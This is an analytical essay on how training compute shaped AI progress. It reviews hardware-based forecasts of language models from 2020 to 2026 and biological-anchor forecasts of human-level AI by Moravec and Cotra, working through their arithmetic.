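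Using data on finished models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They say that the compute of the best model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold between 2023 and early 2025, while methods that all developers share improved 7.5-fold. The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. It compares Llama 2 70B, which took about 8e23 FLOP, with GPT-4.5, for which the middle of Epoch AI's cluster estimates implies about 2.3e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. That is less than 300-fold growth. Compute still grew much faster than shared methods improved, but it may account for a smaller share of performance than they calculate.

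*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to use it. Better algorithms would then be no substitute for hardware. Real progress is less extreme, since DeepSeek-V3 reached GPT-4's level with less compute. But V3 still used ten times GPT-3's compute, which made it a very large run by the standards of a few years before.

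### Old hardware with later methods

If somebody had known DeepSeek's recipe in advance, a GPT-4-level model would have become affordable much earlier. The next table shows the costs given above for a GPT-4-scale run divided by 6.4, with the same chip prices and 35% utilisation.

| Chip | Chips for a 95-day run | Purchase cost | Amortised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80, November 2014 | 143,000 | $1.4 billion | $120 million |
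| P100, June 2016 | 60,000 | $660 million | $55 million |
| V100, March 2018 | 9,100 | $220 million | $19 million |
| A100, May 2020 | 3,600 | $110 million | $9 million |

A GPT-4-scale cluster cost $1.4 billion in 2018. In late 2014, the same sum would have bought a cluster big enough to supply V3's compute. By 2020, the 10,000 V100s that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 could have supplied that compute in 3.3 months at 30% utilisation, or in five months at the 20% that GPT-3 achieved. OpenAI therefore had enough hardware for a GPT-4-level model more than two years before it trained one, but it lacked V3's training methods.

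V3's algorithms also make it easier to believe that gaming cards would have sufficed in 2012. Training V3 would have taken about 530,000 GTX 580s running for three months, instead of 3.4 million. The cards would have cost $160 million at $300 each, and the whole cluster $500 million to $800 million, which a large company could have paid. But V3's design reduces memory less than it reduces arithmetic. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 11 TB, so a single copy would have filled at least 3,600 of the 3 GB cards before storing any intermediate results. Its experts would also have had to exchange data constantly over a slow network.

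Titan, unlike the cluster of gaming cards, existed. Even at its 32-bit speed, it would have needed five or six years to do as much computation as V3's training took, and six months to match GPT-3's. So whether a real computer of 2012 could have trained a GPT-4-level model depends on whether a model like gpt-oss-20b is good enough to count as one, and on whether it could be trained without help from larger models.

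There was no prospect of training a GPT-4-level model with the methods of 2012. If matching GPT-4's performance with LSTMs had taken 3,400 times as much compute, the run would have needed about 7e28 FLOP, and finishing it in three months would have required more than 11 billion gaming cards. The factor of 3,400 was extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, and on the same curves the gap would be even wider at GPT-4's scale.

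Dependence on scale doesn't weaken the claim about what 2012 hardware could have done with today's methods, because the imagined cluster is large enough to benefit from them. It does affect whether anyone in 2012 could have discovered those methods. Researchers might have been able to discover the transformer. In an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which Epoch AI quotes, it was already 26 times as efficient as the LSTM at 3e16 FLOP. AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done fifty times that much computation in six days. A researcher who had thought of the design could have seen its advantage on a gaming computer, although Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also used later improvements and a large collection of web text.

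Other parts of the recipe would have been much harder to find. Researchers at Google DeepMind had to train many models to learn the right balance between parameters and text, because earlier work with smaller models had given the wrong answer. Synthetic text and distillation need a capable model to produce the material. A developer in 2012 with a promising result at 3e16 FLOP would have had to trust that it would hold with eight orders of magnitude more compute before ordering the cards.

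## Forecasts of language models made from hardware, 2020 to 2026

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Andy Jones predicted that it would set off projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". Google took more than three years to publish a model that large, and Facebook, by then called Meta, took four. Other forecasters also used hardware and budgets to predict the next language models, and some were much more accurate than Jones.

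### A hundred times larger within months

The argument in *Are we in an AI overhang?* was mostly about money. GPT-3's computing cost was negligible compared with the budgets of the largest technology companies, and Jones guessed that staff had added only about $10 million. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. Jones therefore expected executives to spend $1 billion or more on a larger GPT as soon as they saw it as a product rather than basic research.

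Jones also considered what might prevent this. Competition could drive profits towards zero, because a company has no legal protection against others training a similar model. A model a thousand times larger might cost $2 a page to run, which he still thought cheap compared with human work. OpenAI's formulas suggested that the gains from scale would break down at around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 8.6e23 FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used about 24 times that amount, so this limit didn't hold.

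GPT-4 came closest to his prediction, with 67 times GPT-3's compute, but OpenAI released it almost three years after the GPT-3 paper. Google's largest follow-up by the spring of 2022 was PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute.

The budget argument is fairly sound. At the V100 prices given earlier, a cluster that could do 3.1e25 FLOP in 95 days would have cost about $2.1 billion. Jones put the capital spending of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $20 billion a year each, so any of them could have afforded it. The timescale of "months" was unrealistic whatever their executives believed, because the cluster would have needed about 87,000 V100s, or about a fifth of the Nvidia data-centre capacity installed at the end of 2019. Jones himself noted that Nvidia could hardly raise production within months, and that methods for linking so many chips might take even longer to test.

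Gwern blamed the rivals' inaction on a lack of conviction, and traced that lack to each laboratory's approach. On this account, Google Brain wanted research it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind, Google's other laboratory, expected general intelligence to require something like a brain, which it would have to invent module by module. With less money and fewer people, OpenAI couldn't have beaten DeepMind at that approach, so it lost little by betting on scale.

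Another reader asked whether Google might be right. Running the algorithms of 1997 on enormous computers would have improved them without making them useful, and the same could be true of GPT-3's successors. Jones gave that at least a 30% chance, but thought the other 70% easily justified betting a billion dollars on a product that might be worth a trillion.

Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill". He now thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, though a tenfold one was still possible. PaLM came close to a tenfold increase a year later. Jones wrote that he had treated his own strong reaction to GPT-3 as typical, and that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had expected. He still believed the overhang existed. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern reported that both of Google's laboratories had moved a long way towards scaling.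 This shift fits Gwern's explanation, but Google also had better chips by then.

### A training run that costs as much as America produces

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the opposite direction. They took the growth of the largest training runs as given and asked when nobody could pay for them any more. In 2018 OpenAI had found that the compute of the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and priced it at $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, the cost on Google's TPU v3 chips at full speed:

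cost of the largest run ≈ $450 million × 2^(months after the end of 2021 ÷ 3.4)

| Date on the trend | Cost of the largest run | What costs about the same |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of the economy |
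| June 2026 | about $26 trillion | The yearly output of the United States |

Actual training costs by June 2026 were far below this figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4, one of the most expensive runs with a published estimate, at around $500 million, which is about 50,000 times less.

Lohn and Musser argued that the trend would have to break within two or three years, and perhaps already had. They did not expect anyone to spend such sums. The assumption of a 3.4-month doubling failed, as they predicted. Falling chip prices could not have sustained the trend for much longer. If FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would still double every 3.7 months, and the date would move only to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027.

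GPT-3 was already well below the trend, using 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days of compute when the trend predicted 20,000. For August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, the trend predicted about five million, roughly twenty times what GPT-4 used. Between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, the compute of OpenAI's largest model grew about 4.5x a year. If costs keep rising at the 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues measured, a training run in the late 2030s will cost as much as the American economy produces in a year.

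Their estimate of chip supply was also wrong, but the error had little effect on the forecast date. They assumed data centres' share of Nvidia's chips equalled their share of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost far more than gaming cards. This gave about 35 million AI chips a year from all makers, probably more than ten times too many. When demand doubles every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in supply moves the date by less than a year.

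Lohn and Musser correctly expected a slowdown but overestimated its severity. They thought traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could split a transformer across many more chips than the 4,480 used for Megatron-Turing NLG. They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, such as the programming tool Codex. About four months after their report, OpenAI began training GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 chips.

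Yet their estimate for GPT-4 was good. Using OpenAI's formulas, they calculated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.9e25 FLOP. That is less than twice the usual estimate for the real model, and their 7,600 chips for a year are close to the 6,500 chip-years in the leaked account. Much of this accuracy was luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Their figures imply 17.5 trillion parameters and about 370 billion training tokens. According to the leak, GPT-4 uses about 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens, so their parameter count was about 60 times too high and their token count 35 times too low.

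### Predicting GPT-4 a month before its release

*GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from February 2023, is a more detailed attempt to predict performance from hardware. GPT-4 had finished training six months earlier, but outsiders knew almost nothing about it. The forecast assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s, each performing 160 trillion FLOP/s, running for one to six months. The median estimate of training compute was 5.6e24 FLOP, with a 50% probability of a value between 3.2e24 and 9.7e24.

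The next step was to find a suitable size and amount of text for that compute, using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. The post settled on 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The same law then gives the model's loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28 ≈ 1.873

Five earlier models had both a calculated loss and a score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. A straight line through them is roughly

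MMLU score in per cent ≈ 459 − 203 × loss

which gives 78.9% for GPT-4.

| | Predicted | Actual or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.6e24 FLOP | 2.1e25 FLOP |
| Chips | 2,000 to 15,000 A100s | about 25,000 A100s |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 13 trillion |
| MMLU score | 78.9% | 86.4% |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in a second version |
| Type of input | Text | Text and images |

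The forecast of compute was too low by a factor of 3.7, mostly because the cluster was larger than expected. Readers had warned of this. One pointed out that in May 2020 Microsoft had announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, and another that OpenAI had greatly expanded its cluster since then.

The forecast missed GPT-4's MMLU score by 7.5 percentage points. It implied that GPT-4 would get 21% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the actual 13.6%. Most of this error came from the compute estimate. With the leaked figures of 280 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the same two formulas give a loss of about 1.83 and a score of about 88%, close to the actual 86.4%. The match is partly luck, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that use all their parameters for every token, and GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens include repeats. Still, someone who knew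 the size of OpenAI's cluster could have predicted GPT-4's exam results reasonably well.

The post relied on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for GPT-4's release date and did not try to derive it from hardware. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of release by May 2023. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023.

### How long the other developers took

If hardware set the date, companies with similar hardware should have trained similar models at about the same time. In its latest published count, from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It couldn't tell whether another 22 models also exceeded that amount. The table lists the first such model from each of eight OpenAI competitors.

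| Developer | First model above 1e25 FLOP | Released or announced | Months after GPT-4's release | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 8 | 1.0e25 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 9 | 5.0e25 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 10 | 1.2e25 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 11 | 1.1e25 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 | 1.6e25 |
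| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 15 | 1.8e25 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 3.8e25 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 17 | 3.0e25 |

Some of these figures are rough. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3 Opus's compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

At least two of the eight had the hardware much earlier. According to *GPT-4 Predictions*, Nvidia built Selene, a supercomputer with 4,480 A100s, in 2020. Selene could have done 1e25 FLOP in five and a half months, and GPT-4's whole training run in eleven, at the 160 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Nvidia and Microsoft reached in 2021. At 35% utilisation, these would have taken 8 and 17 months. Nvidia owned the machine and employed some of the people who knew best how to use it, but it didn't publish its first model trained with that much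 compute until June 2024. Its main business was selling chips, so it had less reason than OpenAI to use Selene for a year to train one model.

Google could also have gone first. The 6,144 TPUs it used to train PaLM could have done 1e25 FLOP in about five months at 45% utilisation. A run that started at the beginning of 2022 could have finished that summer, well over a year before Google announced Gemini.

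Mistral, by contrast, started only in the spring of 2023 and released a model trained with an estimated 1.1e25 FLOP less than a year later. By then a new company with enough money and experienced staff could get access to the hardware almost immediately.

Disbelief explains part of Google's delay but probably not all of it. According to a later account by Gwern, researchers were already saying half a year after the GPT-3 paper that its results had been obvious, and by 2022 some dismissed better results from larger models as mere engineering. So Google had largely accepted the case for scale by 2022, but Gemini still took until the end of 2023. Designing the model, assembling the training text, training it and testing it may account for much of that time.

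All eight models appeared within nine months of one another, although their developers had previously had very different access to chips, so a common trigger seems likely. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that customers would pay for such models, which made it easier to raise money for them. Nvidia's H100 became available in quantity during 2023, so cheaper computation may also have contributed. The dates alone can't separate the two effects.

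### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

After GPT-4, hardware grew much faster than the training runs of the best models. Lee calculates that the Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month in December 2025, could do about 70 in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4. But according to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its compute. There were larger runs, but some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors.

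OpenAI's own large run was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that it used 6.4e25 FLOP. The cluster sizes and training times that Epoch AI used to estimate the run's cost are based on better evidence, and they imply between 1.1e26 and 4.9e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. The blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2e26 FLOP, which is within that range.

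GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment, but that doesn't show that extra compute had stopped helping. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, using nearly the same methods, so the models differed mainly in compute. tmychow fitted a trend to their scores and found that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better. But competitors did better for less. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

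Each earlier GPT model had taken roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The main reason was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. Developers used it to make reasoning models. They had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, as for post-training, which covers everything afterward. From around September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

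Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new techniques could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data. It varies from test to test and excludes the cost of experiments.

This explains why a smaller run was enough, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks time was the main constraint. A larger model takes longer to generate its practice answers, so each experiment costs more, and OpenAI also lacked enough suitable problems. Competitors were ahead in programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

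Reasoning also shifts some of the cost from training to use. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens before answering performs

2 × 1e11 × 1e4 = 2e15 FLOP per answer

Ten billion such answers would take as much computation as GPT-4's training. This computation doesn't count as training compute, although the model might fail many of the problems without it. A date based on training compute alone is therefore a weaker guide to a reasoning model's ability than it was to GPT-4's. For the same reason, Epoch AI doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores. Training on text written by a larger model causes a similar difficulty, because it is unclear whether the larger model's compute should count.

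Epoch AI expects the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it reaches the same level in eight months, after which further increases are expensive. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Runs of 2e29 FLOP by 2030

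In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training runs of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about 4x a year, and Epoch examined whether any of four physical constraints would stop that growth.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
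| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips for training | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within the cluster | Limited by the steps a run must do in sequence | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power is likely to run short first. Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s, which need about 27 MW with cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, shorter numbers to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long:

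27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

It estimated that American data centres would have about 30 GW of power for AI in 2030, and that the best-supplied company could put 26% of it, or 8 GW, into a single training run. The margin is narrow, and the 26% is a guess about how companies will divide the supply.

Epoch AI forecast only what would be technically feasible. It did not try to predict whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for such a training run.

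So far the hardware is growing fast enough. Lee projects that, if construction goes to plan, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Over nine months, the longest run Epoch AI considered, that comes to 4e28 FLOP, or about 8e28 if 8-bit numbers double the speed. A single site would then be within a factor of three of the forecast, three years early.

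The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. At 4.6e26 FLOP, it was about five times larger than 4x annual growth from Llama 3.1 would give for that date. The same growth from Llama 3.1 would put the largest run at about 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming developers keep enlarging their training runs.

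Money may become a constraint before 2030. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and increasing it much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

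No estimate of training compute with a documented method seems to exist for closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes none from that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the computing capacity of five developers among research, training and serving users, but doesn't cover individual models. Some informal guesses exist, such as a forum commenter's 1.3e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders still can't check whether it took more training compute than GPT-4.5.

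## Forecasts of human-level AI made from compute

Jones, Lohn and Musser could extrapolate from GPT-3, which already existed. Forecasts of human-level AI have no such starting point, because nobody knows how much computation it would take. The two best-known forecasts estimate that amount from biology. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who expected that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines, published his in 1998. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated hers in 2020.

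### Moravec's brain for $1,000

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1 million points × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

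The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers can reproduce its functions as efficiently as the retina's.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program took about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so their close match seemed to support the estimate. But he had no independent evidence for that efficiency, and better software has since invalidated the comparison.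 In Hippke's test, Stockfish 8 needed only 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level, about 44,000 times less than Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency at chess would be less than one millionth.

Moravec also needed a price to predict when human-like machines would arrive. He argued that they would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS at that price would take 26.6 doublings. A simplified version of his extrapolation shows how much the date depends on the doubling time.

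| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | Year in which $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | From the war to about 1980 | 2043 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 2030 |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2017 |

Moravec settled on the 2020s and expected home computers to reach the threshold before 2030.

That forecast was good if graphics cards count. The RTX 4090 of 2022 performs 6.6e14 8-bit operations per second for $1,599, so $1,000 bought about 4e14. This comparison overstates the card's performance, since an 8-bit multiplication is much simpler than a general-purpose instruction. Ordinary processors fell far short. The 2019 computer in Hippke's test ran at about 100,000 MIPS, a speed Moravec had expected single chips to exceed by about 2008. Part of the reason may be that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, as the magazine Asterisk reports.

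Moravec's economic argument held up less well. Companies have bought clusters worth hundreds of millions of dollars for AI, and he had noticed that this could be profitable because a program trained once on a big computer can be copied to any number of small ones. But he gave no figure for the training. His threshold covers only running a finished mind, and BlueGene/L exceeded it in 2005, although it was far too slow to train GPT-4. With 280 billion parameters in use, GPT-4 needs about 5.6e12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, an eighteenth of Moravec's threshold.

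### Whether software keeps pace with hardware

Moravec (1998) wrote in the book chapter *Power and Presence* that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He meant that software would be ready when the hardware was, and he cited earlier programs as evidence. Vision programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text used hand-made rules at 10 MIPS and learned new typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

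He used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs still ran on about 1 MIPS, because researchers moved from the largest machines to cheaper shared ones and then to $10,000 workstations. After 1990, the power available to AI programs grew to 500 MIPS in eight years, and speech recognition and translation began to work.

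Moravec's best evidence is chess. Computer companies kept lending chess programmers their fastest machines, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades in which other AI research stalled. The comparison is useful because both fields had access to the same general ideas, but hardware wasn't the only difference, since chess also attracted talented programmers and is an easier problem than vision or language. Even if Moravec was right that a shortage of computing held AI back, it doesn't follow that the shortage ends at 1e14 operations per second.

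### Cotra's six thresholds

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained that she used the date when this training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date TAI arrives, and that the real date could be earlier or later.

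Ajeya Cotra considered six candidate thresholds, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm. For the other four, she assumed a model that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain and estimated how much data it would need.

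For three of these, the neural network anchors, the formula is

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra put the brain at about 1e15 FLOP/s and assumed the model would need ten times as many FLOP per subjective second, because she judged the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. Such a model would have about 3e14 parameters. She assumed, based on the scaling laws of the time, that the number of data points grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, which gives a median of about 22 trillion data points.

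The seconds per data point, or effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, while learning to run a company might take years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty. With 32 seconds, the middle of her short range on a logarithmic scale, the result is

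1e16 × 32 × 2.2e13 ≈ 7e30 FLOP

This is close to the 1e31 that she gives as the median for the short horizon.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Assumed halving time from better algorithms | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Short horizon | Up to 17 minutes per data point | 1e31 | 3 years | 100x |
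| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 2 years | 100,000x |

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report, gives different values for some of these medians, including 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one. Cotra gave the medium horizon 30% of the weight, the short and long horizons a combined 35%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

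### From a threshold to a year

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold improvement. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her price trend nearly matches the one Epoch AI later measured for GPUs. Her assumed spending growth after 2025 is 1.4x a year, much slower than the 2.4x that Cottier and colleagues found for the years since 2016.

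The short-horizon anchor shows how these trends produce a date. Suppose that the largest run in 2025 costs $1 billion:

FLOP per dollar in 2025 = 1e17 × 2^(5 ÷ 2.5) = 4e17

affordable run in 2025 = $1 billion × 4e17 = 4e26 FLOP

threshold in 2025 = 1e31 ÷ 2^(5 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.1e30 FLOP

The threshold is about 7,900 times as large as the affordable run, a gap of 13 doublings. Cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together close it at

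1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23 doublings a year

The run becomes affordable after 10.5 years, in mid-2035, at a price of about $38 billion. With half the starting budget, it would take about ten months longer. The same method gives about 2043 for the medium horizon. Cotra combined the full range of values for all the anchors and got a 10% chance that the run would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

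### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. First, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could build the rest. She also thought such a model might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

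Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years in the short-horizon example. Most of the ten-year revision therefore seems to come from a changed view of what the model must do, not from new information about chips.

Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. But it raises the compute estimate from Cotra's method, which fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain and so needs more data under the rule. At 20 data points per parameter, 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 data points, about 270 times her median. A reader of her update argued that the brain may be a poor guide to model size, because an animal can't double its training data without living twice as long,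 and so evolution may have favoured larger brains than an AI developer would choose.

### What went wrong, as seen from 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the late date mainly to underestimated algorithmic progress. It relies on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. The forecasts implied that effective compute, the product of actual compute and algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6x a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7x a year. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3x. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate of effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

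Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test but not at a transformative model. Alexander argues that she should have chosen a faster rate, because the easy gains on an old test had already been made and harder tasks left more room for improvement.

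Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into this later version, the median was 2030. The short-horizon example shows which inputs can change a date by that much.

| Change to the short-horizon example | Affordable in |
|---|---|
| None | 2035 |
| Nearly ten times as many FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 2032 |
| Spending grows 2.4x a year after 2025 | 2031 |
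| Algorithms improve 3x a year, up to Cotra's limit of 100x | 2033 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year without a limit | 2027 |
| 20 data points for each parameter | about 2043 |

The limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as the rate. At 3x a year, algorithms would have reached Cotra's hundredfold limit by 2024, and the date would move by less than two years. Without the limit, it would move by almost eight. The 3x figure is itself uncertain, with published estimates running from 1.57x to 60x. If the lowest is right, Cotra's assumption was only slightly too cautious. Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who objected that Cotra had entered such rates as single values, which made the final range too narrow. Her report gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

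Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems had not been transformative, even though METR, an organisation that tests them, had found that they could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes how quickly a model gets feedback during training. Developers trained these systems largely by next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon. The systems' success at hour-long tasks is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than Cotra expected, though reinforcement learning on longer problems has also contributed.

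### The lowest threshold and the runs that passed it

Taken literally, the lifetime anchor is about 1e24 FLOP, the amount a brain working at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in 32 years. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs in other fields are usually less efficient than nature's. She also reasoned that if so little compute were enough, existing projects would probably have succeeded already. Whether anyone has passed the anchor depends on whether it is set at the literal figure or at Cotra's median.

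| Version of the lifetime anchor | FLOP | Comparison with actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 1e14 FLOP/s for 30 years | 1e23 | GPT-3 used three times as much in 2020 |
| A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s for 32 years | 1e24 | PaLM used two and a half times as much, and GPT-4 about twenty times |
| Cotra's median with 2020 methods | 1e28 | Grok-3 used about a twentieth as much in 2025 |
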